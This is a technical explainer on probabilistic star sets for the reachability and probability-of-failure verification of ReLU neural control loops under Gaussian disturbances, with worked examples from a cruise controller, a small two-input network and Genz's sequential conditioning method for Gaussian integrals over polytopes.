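# Probabilistic star sets for neural control loops with Gaussian disturbances

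## Neural control loops, Gaussian disturbances and star sets

A neural control loop is a physical system, called the plant, whose control input comes from a neural network at each time step. For example, in a car with a learned cruise controller, the network receives the distance and relative speed of the car ahead every tenth of a second and outputs an acceleration command. The car moves under that command, and new readings go back into the network. Verifying such a loop means using its equations to work out whether it can enter states that its designers regard as unsafe, or how likely it is to enter them. Probabilistic star sets, or ProbStars, are a way to compute that likelihood when the uncertainty is Gaussian. They extend the older star sets, which carry no probabilities.

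### The loop and its symbols

The loops that ProbStars handle have a linear plant and run in discrete time:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E w(k), with u(k) = f(x(k)).

The state x(k) is a vector of n numbers that describes the plant at step k. The control input is u(k), and w(k) is a Gaussian random disturbance. The matrices A, B and E are fixed. A describes how the plant moves on its own, B how the control affects it, and E how the disturbance enters. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a loop of this kind for a robot that steers around obstacles. In that loop, E is the identity matrix, so the disturbance acts directly on every coordinate of the state.

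The controller f is a ReLU network. Each hidden layer takes a vector h, computes Wh + b from trained weights W and biases b, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each entry, which replaces negative values with zero. The output layer usually omits the ReLU. Star set methods rely on the fact that such a network is piecewise affine. For all network inputs x that give the same neurons a negative input, the output is u = Gx + g, where G and g depend on which neurons those are.

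Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, a paper on a MATLAB verification tool of that name, work through a cruise controller in detail. Its state has six entries: the position, speed and acceleration of the lead car (p₁, v₁, a₁) and of the car behind it that the network drives (p₂, v₂, a₂). The input u is the acceleration that the network commands. The real acceleration lags behind the command, and without air drag it follows da₂/dt = −2a₂ + 2u. Holding u constant for 0.1 seconds and integrating gives three rows of A and B:

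p₂(k+1) = p₂(k) + 0.1 v₂(k) + 0.0047 a₂(k) + 0.0003 u(k)

v₂(k+1) = v₂(k) + 0.0906 a₂(k) + 0.0094 u(k)

a₂(k+1) = 0.8187 a₂(k) + 0.1813 u(k)

The network has five layers of 20 neurons. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 version of this benchmark, in which the network's inputs are a set speed, a desired time gap, the controlled car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. The set speed and the time gap are constants and the other inputs are linear in x, so the command is a function of the state.

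The NNV example has no random term, and its lead driver brakes with a fixed command of −5 m/s². A natural way to add a disturbance is to let w(k) be that command, with a Gaussian distribution of mean −5. E is then a single column that feeds w into the lead car's position, speed and acceleration, with the same coefficients that u has for the car behind. The safety rule requires the distance p₁ − p₂ to be at least 10 + 1.4v₂ metres, which is 52 metres at 30 m/s. The rule is linear in the state, so the unsafe states form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary.

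### Whether a failure is possible, and how probable it is

The reachable set R(k) contains every state the loop can occupy at step k, over all starting states in a given initial set and all values the disturbance can take. If none of the sets R(0), …, R(N) overlaps the unsafe region, the loop cannot fail within N steps. Tran and colleagues ran this test on the cruise controller with the lead car starting at 29 to 30 m/s, and the distance stayed safe for all 50 steps. When the lead car started at 24 to 25 m/s, the reachable set entered the unsafe region.

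A yes-or-no analysis returns "unsafe" whether nearly all initial states in the set lead to a violation or only a small fraction do. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues call this qualitative verification. Quantitative verification instead computes the probability that x(k) is in the unsafe region at some step k ≤ N.

Gaussian noise makes the yes-or-no question useless. A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so w can take any value. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) gives a simple example in which x(k+1) = x(k) + w(k) and the reachable set is the whole of n-dimensional space. The same holds after one step of the general loop whenever E has rank n, because for any target state, some w then moves the loop there.

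In the cruise controller, a single random number enters a six-dimensional state, so the states reachable in one step do not fill the whole space, but they do include unsafe ones. The lead car's next position contains the term 0.0003 w(0), and since w(0) ranges over all real numbers, so does the distance between the cars. Suppose they start 60 metres apart, both at 30 m/s. To break the 52-metre rule a tenth of a second later, the lead car would have to lose 8 metres in that time, which takes a braking command of about −25,000 m/s². No car can brake that hard, but the Gaussian model gives such braking a positive probability, so the reachable set includes it. Every controller, good or bad, therefore fails a test that requires all reachable states to be safe.

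One remedy is to bound the disturbance and take the worst case within that bound, as Bak and Duggirala (2017) do for linear systems without networks in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) objects that disturbances with known bounds are uncommon in practice and that assuming them makes controllers too cautious. Errors can be unbounded, for instance, when the state comes from a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating it from noisy measurements. Liu and colleagues add that the worst case hardly ever happens. For example, if the bound is three standard deviations, the worst case may be a disturbance of that size in the same direction at all 50 steps. The probability that independent Gaussian noise exceeds even two standard deviations in one direction 50 times running is about 10⁻⁸².

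The other remedy is to compute or bound the probability of failure. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does this because, in general, no controller can keep the state inside a safe set almost surely under unbounded noise. Sun and colleagues divide the state space into polytopes (regions with flat sides), bound the probability of moving from each polytope to each other one, and combine the bounds over time. They use an upper bound because a precise value may be intractable. ProbStars truncate the Gaussian at linear bounds, propagate the truncated distribution through the network and the plant as star sets, and compute the probability of each star. This requires sets that take little computation to transform and that keep their dependence on the original random variables.

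### Star sets and their linear programs

A star set is the set of all points c + Vα whose variables α satisfy Cα ≤ d. The vector c is the centre, the columns of the matrix V are the basis vectors, and the entries of α are the predicate variables. The constraints Cα ≤ d, together called the predicate, fix the set's shape, while c and V place that shape in the state space. Every bounded polytope can be written as a star set.

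Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016), in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*, illustrate the idea with a car that accelerates constantly at 2 m/s² (the units are a convenience here). Its speed v and position p both start somewhere between 2 and 4. As a star, this square has centre (3, 3), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constraints −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. So v = 3 + α₁ and p = 3 + α₂. Two seconds later,

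v = 7 + α₁ and p = 13 + 2α₁ + α₂.

The centre has moved to (7, 13) and the basis vectors are now (1, 2) and (0, 1). The constraints have not changed. The square has become a parallelogram with corners (6, 10), (6, 12), (8, 14) and (8, 16). It leans because a car that started faster has also travelled further.

For any star, an affine map x → Wx + b changes c to Wc + b and V to WV, and leaves C and d unchanged. Intersecting the star with the half-space Hx ≤ g leaves c and V unchanged and adds one constraint, HVα ≤ g − Hc.

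Questions about a star thus become systems of linear inequalities in α, which one can solve by linear programming. A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and its solver also detects when no point satisfies them. A star is empty exactly when no α satisfies Cα ≤ d. To test whether a star intersects an unsafe region with flat sides, one rewrites the region's constraints in terms of α, adds them to the star's own, and uses the solver to check whether any α satisfies them all.

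If there is a wall at position 15 in the example, the car has reached it when 13 + 2α₁ + α₂ ≥ 15, or equivalently 2α₁ + α₂ ≥ 2. The point α = (1, 0) satisfies both this and the original bounds, so a collision is possible. Substituting the same α into the initial star gives a counterexample, a car that starts at position 3 with speed 4 and is at 15 after two seconds. Bak and Duggirala note that for a single half-space it is enough to maximise one linear function. The largest value of 13 + 2α₁ + α₂ is 16, so a wall at 17 is safe.

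Now let the unsafe states be those with p ≥ 15 and v ≤ 6.5. The separate ranges, 6 to 8 for speed and 10 to 16 for position, would not rule out a violation. In the star, v ≤ 6.5 forces α₁ ≤ −0.5, which limits the position to at most 13, so the linear program has no solution. The star keeps the relation between speed and position because they share α₁. This matters in control loops because u(k) is a function of x(k), and an analysis that drops the relation between them accumulates combinations of state and command that never occur together.

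### Exact and over-approximate analysis

The weights and biases of each layer form an affine map, which takes a star exactly to another star. ReLU can require splitting the star. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues illustrate this in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* by applying ReLU to x₁ on the square −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. With c = 0 and V the identity, x₁ equals α₁. Its range crosses zero, so the algorithm splits the star at α₁ = 0. ReLU leaves the half with α₁ ≥ 0 unchanged and sets x₁ to zero in the half with α₁ ≤ 0, which flattens that half to a line segment. The two resulting stars, called branches, have the same two predicate variables. A neuron whose input does not change sign on a star needs no split.

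Exact analysis keeps every branch. A network of N neurons can produce up to 2^N branches, or about 10³⁰ for the cruise controller's 100 neurons. Tran and colleagues report that real networks usually produce far fewer. In a control loop, however, every branch becomes a starting set for the next time step and can split again.

Over-approximate analysis computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set, and with stars it can use only one star per layer. Instead of splitting the star, it introduces a new variable α₃ for the neuron's output and confines it to a triangle: α₃ ≥ 0, α₃ ≥ α₁ and α₃ ≤ (α₁ + 1)/2. The triangle contains all the true outputs, but also some values the neuron cannot output. For example, the neuron outputs 0 at α₁ = 0, but the triangle includes values up to one half. If a specification forbids outputs above 0.4 for inputs within 0.1 of zero, the relaxed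 star violates it even though the exact stars satisfy it.

An over-approximation can therefore prove safety but not a violation. NNV returns "safe" or "unsafe" from an exact analysis, and in the unsafe case it can construct the complete set of starting points that lead to a violation. It returns "safe" or "uncertain" from an over-approximate analysis, and then simulates the system to look for a real counterexample. Tran and colleagues compared the two methods on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. For one safety property, the exact method settled all 45 in 1,371 seconds, while the approximate method took 52 seconds and left 16 undecided.

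Another drawback of relaxation is that it can leave probabilities undetermined. The extra variable α₃ is unknown but not random, so a Gaussian distribution over α₁ and α₂ does not determine the probability of an event that involves α₃. StarV's approximate probabilistic analysis instead reduces computation by discarding low-probability stars.

### From linear systems to StarV

Duggirala and Viswanathan devised the generalized star set for linear systems without neural networks. They used the fact that n + 1 simulations, one from the centre and one for each basis vector, determine the reachable set of an n-dimensional system at a given time. Bak and Duggirala added bounded inputs, which contribute new variables and constraints at every step, and analysed systems with more than 10,000 dimensions. Bak and Duggirala (2017) describe a related tool in *HyLAA*. In 2019 Tran and colleagues extended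 star sets to ReLU networks. Their exact method ran about 19 times faster on average than Reluplex, an earlier exact verifier, on the ACAS Xu networks.

In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) then closed the loop around a linear plant. They verified an emergency braking system on which an older polyhedron method had failed because the method's errors grew too fast from step to step. NNV collected these algorithms in 2020. VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary* dates the tool's third version to 2026 and lists a probabilistic mode among the additions, but that mode uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that calibrates its output sets on samples. StarV, a Python tool from 2025, reimplements the star methods and adds the probabilistic star, whose predicate variables follow a truncated Gaussian distribution.

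## The probabilistic star and how network layers transform it

A probabilistic star, or ProbStar, is a star set whose predicate variables follow a Gaussian distribution. It has four components: a centre c, a basis matrix V, a predicate P with the constraints Cα ≤ d, and a Gaussian distribution N with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. Its points are those of the ordinary star set, c + Vα with Cα ≤ d. The distribution adds a number to this set, the mass of the star:

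m = Pr[Cα ≤ d], where α ~ N(μ, Σ).

The mass is the long-run fraction of draws of α from the whole Gaussian that satisfy the constraints. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) uses this four-part definition. *Perception-based Runtime Monitoring and Verification for Human-Robot Construction Systems* (Pramanik, Choi and colleagues) lists a lower and an upper bound for each predicate variable as separate components. These bounds are linear constraints, so the two definitions describe the same objects.

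The predicate variables may be correlated, but one can always rewrite the star with independent ones. The covariance matrix factors as Σ = LLᵀ, and substituting α = μ + Lz replaces α with a vector z whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rewritten star has centre c + Vμ, basis matrix VL and constraints CLz ≤ d − Cμ, and it has the same points and probability mass as the original.

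In the earlier example, the car accelerates at 2 m/s² from initial speed v = 3 + α₁ and initial position p = 3 + α₂, and the star bounds both predicate variables between −1 and 1. Suppose α₁ and α₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/3, so that the bounds lie three standard deviations from the mean. Each variable falls within its bounds with probability 0.9973, so the mass of the star is 0.9973² = 0.9946. The other 0.0054 is the tail mass, the probability that the car starts outside the square.

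### Mass and conditional probability

"Truncated Gaussian" can mean the Gaussian density set to zero outside the constraints, which integrates to m, or that density divided by m, which integrates to 1. Integrating the first over an event gives the probability that the event occurs and α satisfies the constraints, while integrating the second gives the probability of the event given that α satisfies them.

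With a wall at position 15, the car has reached it after two seconds if 2α₁ + α₂ ≥ 2. The part of the starting star that satisfies this inequality has mass 0.00260. Dividing by the star's total mass, 0.9946, gives the conditional probability, 0.00261. Without truncation, 2α₁ + α₂ is a Gaussian with standard deviation √5/3 ≈ 0.745, and it exceeds 2 with probability 0.0036. The truncated tail therefore holds about half a percent of the distribution but more than a quarter of the collision probability. Failures are often extreme events, so a small tail can contain a large share of them.

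Tran's slides contain both versions. They define the probability of a ProbStar with the full Gaussian, as above, and also give a density that is zero outside the constraints and has a normalising constant. StarV reports the unnormalised mass, as a result for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks shows. For network 1-7 and property 3, Tran and colleagues obtain 500 output stars from the exact analysis, all of them unsafe. StarV gives the probability of violation as 0.986574, while a Monte Carlo run with 10 million samples gives 1. Dividing StarV's figure by the input probability, which is also 0.986574, gives 1 as well. The input probability is 0.9973⁵, the mass of five independent inputs that are each cut off at three standard deviations.

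The right figure depends on what the constraints represent. If they are physical limits, and the Gaussian only describes how the variable is distributed within them, the conditional probability is right. If the variable can exceed the limits, the mass covers only the cases inside them, and the final bounds must account for the tail mass separately. The difference between the two figures grows with the number of variables. Fifty independent variables, each truncated at three standard deviations, have a joint mass of 0.874. Wider limits reduce the difference. Pramanik and colleagues truncate at 4.5 standard deviations, which leaves out about 7 millionths of each variable's probability.

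The conditional probability must always be computed relative to the starting star's constraints. A star gains further constraints as it passes through a network, and normalising by those would give every star probability 1. The unnormalised mass avoids this problem, and masses of different stars can be added directly.

### Affine layers

A layer's weights and biases transform the centre and basis matrix of a ProbStar as they do for any star, since W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + WVα. The random vector α keeps its constraints and distribution, so the star's probability mass is unchanged. Computing the new star takes two matrix multiplications and an addition, with no probability calculations.

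This works because the distribution is defined over the predicate variables α, and the states inherit a distribution as functions of α. An analysis that stored a density over the states would have to recompute it at every layer, and often no density would exist. For example, if a network has 2 inputs and 20 neurons in its first layer, the 20 numbers that enter those neurons always lie on a plane (or something smaller) in 20-dimensional space. The plane has no volume in that space, so a density over the space cannot describe them. The ProbStar can represent them with a V that has 20 rows and 2 columns. Even if a weight matrix of zeros sends every state to the single point b, the star has WV = 0 and keeps its original mass.

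Intersecting a star with a half-space adds a constraint on α. The distribution of α stays the same, but the star's mass falls to the probability that α satisfies both the old constraints and the new one. The calculation for the car and the wall used this kind of intersection.

Pramanik and colleagues also apply the affine rule to a Kalman filter to predict where a worker will walk. The filter corrects a predicted state x with a measurement z by computing (I − KM)x + Kz, where M converts states into measurements and the gain K sets the weight of the correction. For a fixed z this is an affine map, so it produces another ProbStar with the same mass. However, the new ProbStar contains only the randomness already in α and omits the measurement noise. Suppose the state is a single number and the prediction and measurement errors both have variance 1. The best gain is K = 1/2, and the corrected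 estimate has an error variance of 1/2. The affine map halves the spread of x, giving a variance of 1/4, which is too small. To be included, the measurement noise needs its own predicate variable.

### Splitting a star at a ReLU

Consider the ReLU of neuron i. Its input is

xᵢ = cᵢ + Vᵢα,

where cᵢ is the i-th entry of the centre and Vᵢ is the i-th row of the basis matrix. If this changes sign on the star, the exact analysis splits the star along the boundary cᵢ + Vᵢα = 0.

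In the active branch, the neuron's input is at least zero, so the ReLU leaves the centre and the basis matrix unchanged. The branch adds the constraint cᵢ + Vᵢα ≥ 0, which is −Vᵢα ≤ cᵢ in standard form. This adds the row −Vᵢ to C and the entry cᵢ to d.

In the inactive branch, the constraint is reversed to Vᵢα ≤ −cᵢ and the ReLU outputs zero, so cᵢ and every entry of the row Vᵢ are set to zero. Tran and colleagues write this as multiplication by the identity matrix with its i-th diagonal entry set to zero. The constraint uses the values of cᵢ and Vᵢ from before this multiplication.

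VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, a page in the NNV documentation, instead describes this step as setting the corresponding generator column to zero, which is wrong in general. A column of V contains the effect of one predicate variable on all the neurons, while the coefficients for a single neuron are in its row. Zeroing the column is equivalent to zeroing the row when V is the identity matrix, as in the simplest examples. But if the inputs of two neurons are α₁ − α₂ and α₁ + α₂, switching off the first neuron should leave 0 and α₁ + α₂. Zeroing the first column would leave −α₂ and α₂, which changes the second neuron and does not switch off the first.

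Both branches keep the parent's Gaussian distribution over the predicate variables. The split only determines which values of α belong to which branch. Further neurons divide these regions again, so each final branch covers a polytope of α values on which the whole network is one affine function.

### Why the branch masses add up

Let S be the set of α values that satisfy the parent's constraints, and let S⁺ and S⁻ be its parts with cᵢ + Vᵢα ≥ 0 and cᵢ + Vᵢα ≤ 0. Together they cover S, and they overlap only where the neuron's input is exactly zero. Hence

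Pr[α ∈ S⁺] + Pr[α ∈ S⁻] = Pr[α ∈ S] + Pr[α ∈ S and cᵢ + Vᵢα = 0].

The last term is zero whenever the neuron's input varies. Vᵢα is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian, with variance VᵢΣVᵢᵀ. This variance is positive if Σ is positive definite (no nontrivial linear combination of the predicate variables is constant) and Vᵢ is not zero. A Gaussian with positive variance takes any given value, including −cᵢ, with probability zero, so the masses of the two branches sum exactly to the mass of their parent.

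In the degenerate case Vᵢ = 0, the neuron's input is the constant cᵢ on the whole star, so there is nothing to split. The star stays as it is if cᵢ is positive, and the neuron's output is zero if cᵢ is negative or zero. Splitting anyway would be harmless if cᵢ were nonzero, because one branch would be empty. If cᵢ = 0, however, both constraints would become 0 ≤ 0 and both branches would keep the parent's full mass, doubling the total. Tran and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by first computing the range of the neuron's input and splitting only if the lower end is negative and the upper end is positive.

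Affine layers do not change the probability mass, and each split divides it without loss, so the masses of all final branches add up to the input probability. The probability that α satisfies the starting constraints and the network violates a property is therefore the sum of the masses of the unsafe parts of the branches. This sum is correct even if the branches overlap in the output space. For example, two neurons can compute ReLU(α) + ReLU(−α), which is the absolute value of α. If α is a standard Gaussian truncated at ±3, the two branches with positive mass, α ≥ 0 and α ≤ 0, both have the output set [0, 3]. In each branch, outputs of 2 or more have mass 0.0214. These masses add up to 0.0428 because they come from different values of α. A calculation based only on the output sets might count just one of them.

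Combining the constraints of an unsafe output star with the c and V of the starting star gives the set of inputs that lead to that violation. This set has the same mass as the unsafe output star because the mass depends only on the constraints. StarV reports both sets. For ACAS Xu network 1-6 and property 2, Tran and colleagues count 376,352 output stars, of which 80,621 are unsafe, and equally many stars of violating inputs as unsafe output stars.

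Pramanik and colleagues call a ProbStar empty if its probability is zero, which includes some stars that are not geometrically empty. For example, adding the condition α₁ = 0 to the square −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1 leaves a line segment, which contains infinitely many points but has probability zero. Discarding such a star does not affect a probability, but it could remove the only counterexample to a claim that the network is always safe.

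### A network with two inputs

A small network shows all these steps together. It has inputs x₁ and x₂, one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons, and an output layer without ReLUs. All biases are zero. The inputs of the hidden neurons are

h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂,

and the outputs are

y₁ = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂) and y₂ = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂).

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviations 2/3 and 1/3, truncated to −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. As a ProbStar, x₁ = 2α₁/3 and x₂ = α₂/3, where α₁ and α₂ are independent standard Gaussians between −3 and 3. The first affine map gives

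h₁ = (2α₁ − α₂)/3 and h₂ = (2α₁ + α₂)/3.

Both can be positive or negative, so both neurons split. In the plane of α₁ and α₂, the boundaries are the lines α₂ = 2α₁ and α₂ = −2α₁, which cross at the origin and cut the plane into four wedges. The density of two independent standard Gaussians is the same in every direction from the origin, so before truncation the mass of a wedge is its angle divided by 360°. Two of the wedges span 126.9° each, and the other two span 53.1° each.

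| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs in the branch | Output (y₁, y₂) | Mass before truncation | Mass after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | −x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ | (−2x₂, 2x₁) | 0.352 | 0.351 |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ −x₁ | (0, 0) | 0.352 | 0.351 |
| active | inactive | x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₂ ≤ −x₁ | (x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂) | 0.148 | 0.146 |
| inactive | active | x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₂ ≥ −x₁ | (−x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂) | 0.148 | 0.146 |

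The masses sum to 1 before truncation. After truncation they sum to 0.9946 (0.994 from the rounded entries in the table), which is the mass of the starting star.

Suppose an output is unsafe when y₁ ≤ −1 and y₂ ≥ 1. In this network, the first condition implies the second because y₂ ≥ |y₁|. Two of the branches are safe, because the output is (0, 0) when both neurons are inactive, and y₁ cannot be negative when only the first is active.

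When both neurons are active, y₁ = −2x₂, so the output is unsafe if x₂ ≥ 1/2. The branch also requires x₁ ≥ x₂ there. In terms of the predicate variables, the unsafe part is α₂ ≥ 1.5 and α₁ ≥ α₂/2, with both variables at most 3. Writing φ for the standard Gaussian density and Φ for its cumulative distribution function, the mass is

∫ φ(t) [Φ(3) − Φ(t/2)] dt from t = 1.5 to 3, which is 0.01124.

When only the second neuron is active, y₁ = −(x₁ + x₂), so the output is unsafe if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. The branch requires x₁ ≤ x₂. For a given α₂ = t, this leaves α₁ between 1.5 − t/2 and t/2, and the mass is

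∫ φ(t) [Φ(t/2) − Φ(1.5 − t/2)] dt from t = 1.5 to 3, which is 0.00801.

The violation therefore has mass 0.01925, or a probability of 0.01936 given that the inputs lie within their bounds. The two unsafe parts meet along the line x₁ = x₂ and form one region with corners (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 0.5). With two predicate variables, a single integral per star is enough, but stars with many variables require more elaborate numerical integration.

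The output is far from Gaussian, even though the network is tiny and its inputs are Gaussian. Before truncation, the output is exactly (0, 0) with probability 0.352, whereas a Gaussian with positive variance takes any single value with probability zero. With probability 0.295, the output lies on one of the two half-lines y₂ = y₁ and y₂ = −y₁ that start at the origin. The remaining probability of 0.352 has a density over the plane.

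Ignoring this can cause large errors. Suppose we replace the output distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, again without truncation. Then y₁ and y₂ are uncorrelated, with means 0 and 0.595 and standard deviations 0.423 and 0.760. This Gaussian gives the unsafe region a probability of 0.0027, but the true value is 0.0201, more than seven times as large. ProbStars avoid this error because they never fit a distribution to the output.

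The branch with output (0, 0) also shows how the degenerate case arises. If the two outputs also had ReLUs, each ReLU's input would be zero throughout this branch. Splitting at both would create four copies of the branch, and the analysis would count its mass of 0.351 four times.

### Other piecewise linear activation functions

The argument for ReLU works because linear inequalities divide the neuron's inputs into finitely many pieces, and the activation function is affine on each piece. StarV uses the same procedure for LeakyReLU and Satlin, which also have these properties.

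LeakyReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope γ, such as 0.01. It splits the star at zero with the same two constraints as ReLU, but the branch with negative inputs multiplies cᵢ and Vᵢ by γ instead of setting them to zero. If the example's two hidden neurons were LeakyReLUs with γ = 0.1, the four wedges and their masses would be the same. In the branch where both neurons are inactive, however, the output would be (−0.2x₂, 0.2x₁), so the output would no longer equal (0, 0) with positive probability.

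Satlin, short for saturating linear, returns 0 for inputs below 0, the input itself between 0 and 1, and 1 for inputs above 1, so it needs up to three branches. The middle branch keeps cᵢ and Vᵢ and adds two constraints, cᵢ + Vᵢα ≥ 0 and cᵢ + Vᵢα ≤ 1. Each outer branch adds one constraint and sets the row Vᵢ to zero, with cᵢ = 0 in the lower branch and cᵢ = 1 in the upper one. As with ReLU, the branches' probability masses add up to the parent's, because the branches overlap only where the input is exactly 0 or 1.

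For example, suppose a network controls a throttle through a final Satlin neuron, where an output of 0 means closed and 1 means fully open. If the neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the throttle is closed with probability 0.159, fully open with probability 0.159, and partly open otherwise. Real actuators have such limits too, so a command distribution with positive probability at its end points is realistic. However, N neurons can now produce up to 3^N branches instead of 2^N.

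### Why relaxed activation functions lose the distribution

The triangle relaxation adds a predicate variable for the neuron's output and bounds its values, but does not specify a probability distribution over them. In the real network, this variable equals ReLU(cᵢ + Vᵢα), so α determines it exactly, but the relaxation drops that equation.

Suppose a single neuron's input α₁ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/3, truncated to −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1. Its relaxed output β satisfies β ≥ 0, β ≥ α₁ and β ≤ (α₁ + 1)/2. Every permitted β is at least 0.4 when α₁ ≥ 0.4, but only some are when α₁ is between −0.2 and 0.4. From the relaxed star alone, we can therefore conclude only that the probability mass of β ≥ 0.4 lies between 0.114, the mass of α₁ ≥ 0.4, and 0.724, the mass of α₁ ≥ −0.2. The true value is 0.114.

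Giving β its own distribution does not help. Suppose β were an independent standard Gaussian, so that the mass formula applied to the enlarged star. The triangle limits β to an interval of length at most 1/2, and the standard Gaussian density never exceeds 0.399, so the enlarged star would have a mass below 0.2, compared with 0.9973 for its parent. Most of the probability would seem to have disappeared, even though the enlarged star contains every output the real neuron can produce.

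A relaxation still gives guaranteed bounds on the probability of a violation if the original variables α keep their distribution and β is left without one. The mass of the α values for which a violation is possible is an upper bound, and the mass of those for which it is certain is a lower bound. These bounds are very loose for the network with two inputs. The inputs h₁ and h₂ of its hidden neurons both range from −3 to 3, and the relaxation allows each neuron's output to be anything from ReLU(h) to (h + 3)/2. A violation is then possible on a region of mass 0.72, which is the upper bound. It is certain only at the corner x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, which has mass zero, so the lower bound is 0. The true probability is 0.01925.

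Splitting narrows such bounds, because a neuron that has been split no longer needs a relaxation. *BaB-prob* (2025) computes linear bounds on the probability and splits neurons when those bounds are too loose to decide whether a property holds. In tests on two toy networks, its answers matched the known ones, while PROVEN, an earlier probabilistic verifier, and a method based on semidefinite programming (a form of convex optimisation) left some properties undecided. BaB-prob can stop splitting as soon as the bounds show whether a probability is above or below a required level. An exact ProbStar analysis has to split every neuron whose input changes sign, but the resulting branches determine the probability itself.

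The sigmoid activation function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is curved everywhere, so no finite number of splits makes it affine. A condition on a single sigmoid neuron is still linear in the neuron's input, because the function always increases, but a condition on the sum of several outputs in the next layer generally is not. For two neurons with inputs α₁ and α₂, the outputs add up to 1.5 at (3, 0.19), (1.10, 1.10) and (0.19, 3). These points do not lie on a straight line, so constraints of the form Cα ≤ d cannot exactly describe the region where the sum is at least 1.5. Star methods can enclose the sigmoid between straight lines, but this again introduces a variable without a distribution. StarV therefore accepts sigmoid and tanh networks for yes-or-no verification but restricts its probabilistic analysis to piecewise linear activation functions.

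## Estimating the probability of one star

The probability of a star with k predicate variables is the integral of a Gaussian density over a k-dimensional polytope. This integral has no closed form in general. In *Linear-Cost Vecchia Approximation of Multivariate Normal Probabilities*, Cao and Katzfuss (2023) therefore estimate such probabilities by Monte Carlo integration, which averages a function over many sampled points.

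The mass has a closed form in a few simple cases. With one variable it is Φ(u) − Φ(l), and for a box of independent variables it is a product of such differences. But a ReLU split usually cuts the box diagonally, and the product formula then no longer applies. StarV's exact analysis therefore computes the resulting polytopes exactly but estimates their masses numerically.

### The standard form

The first step is to replace α by independent standard Gaussian variables z, using the substitution α = μ + Lz from the previous section. The star's constraints become

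l ≤ Cz ≤ u,

where C now stands for the old constraint matrix times L. A row with only an upper limit has −∞ as its entry in l. Tran writes the ProbStar density in this form. It is also the starting point of Botev (2016), in *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions*, which develops one of the two main methods for estimating the mass.

The unsafe piece of the two-input network in which both neurons are active can serve as an example. Its variables are already standard Gaussians, so z = α. Leaving out the limit z₁ ≤ 3 for the moment, two rows remain:

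1.5 ≤ z₂ ≤ 3

0 ≤ z₁ − z₂/2

Their mass is 0.01133, slightly more than the 0.01124 of the full piece.

### Sequential conditioning

In 1992, Alan Genz published the other main method, which handles one variable at a time. *Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints* (Gessner, Kanjilal and Hennig, 2019) reports that comparative studies found it the most accurate across a wide range of test problems, and that it became the default choice.

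Suppose C is square with independent rows. One can then factor it as C = TQ, where T is lower triangular and Q is a rotation or reflection. The vector x = Qz is again standard Gaussian, because the standard Gaussian density is the same in every direction. T is the Cholesky factor of CCᵀ, the covariance matrix of Cz. In terms of x, the first row of constraints involves only x₁, the second only x₁ and x₂, and so on. Once x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ have values, row i confines xᵢ to an interval from aᵢ to bᵢ, with

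aᵢ = (lᵢ − Tᵢ₁x₁ − … − Tᵢ,ᵢ₋₁xᵢ₋₁)/Tᵢᵢ

and the same formula for bᵢ with uᵢ in place of lᵢ. (If Tᵢᵢ is negative, flipping the sign of xᵢ makes it positive.)

To sample xᵢ from the part of the Gaussian inside its interval, take a number wᵢ between 0 and 1 and set

xᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Φ(aᵢ) + wᵢ[Φ(bᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ)]).

This change of variables turns the polytope into a unit cube, and the mass becomes

m = ∫ [Φ(b₁) − Φ(a₁)] × … × [Φ(b_k) − Φ(a_k)] dw₁ … dw_{k−1}.

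The last variable needs no sample, since only the probability of its interval enters the product.

In the example, the rotation swaps the variables, so x₁ = z₂ and x₂ = z₁. The first interval runs from 1.5 to 3 and has probability 0.0655. Taking w₁ = 0.5 gives x₁ = 1.824. The second row then requires x₂ ≥ 0.912, which has probability 0.181, and the product of the two probabilities is 0.0118. Other values of w₁ give products between 0.0044 and 0.0148, whereas each draw in plain sampling gives only a 0 or a 1. To reach a standard error of 1% of the mass, sequential conditioning needs about 500 random draws here and plain sampling about 870,000.

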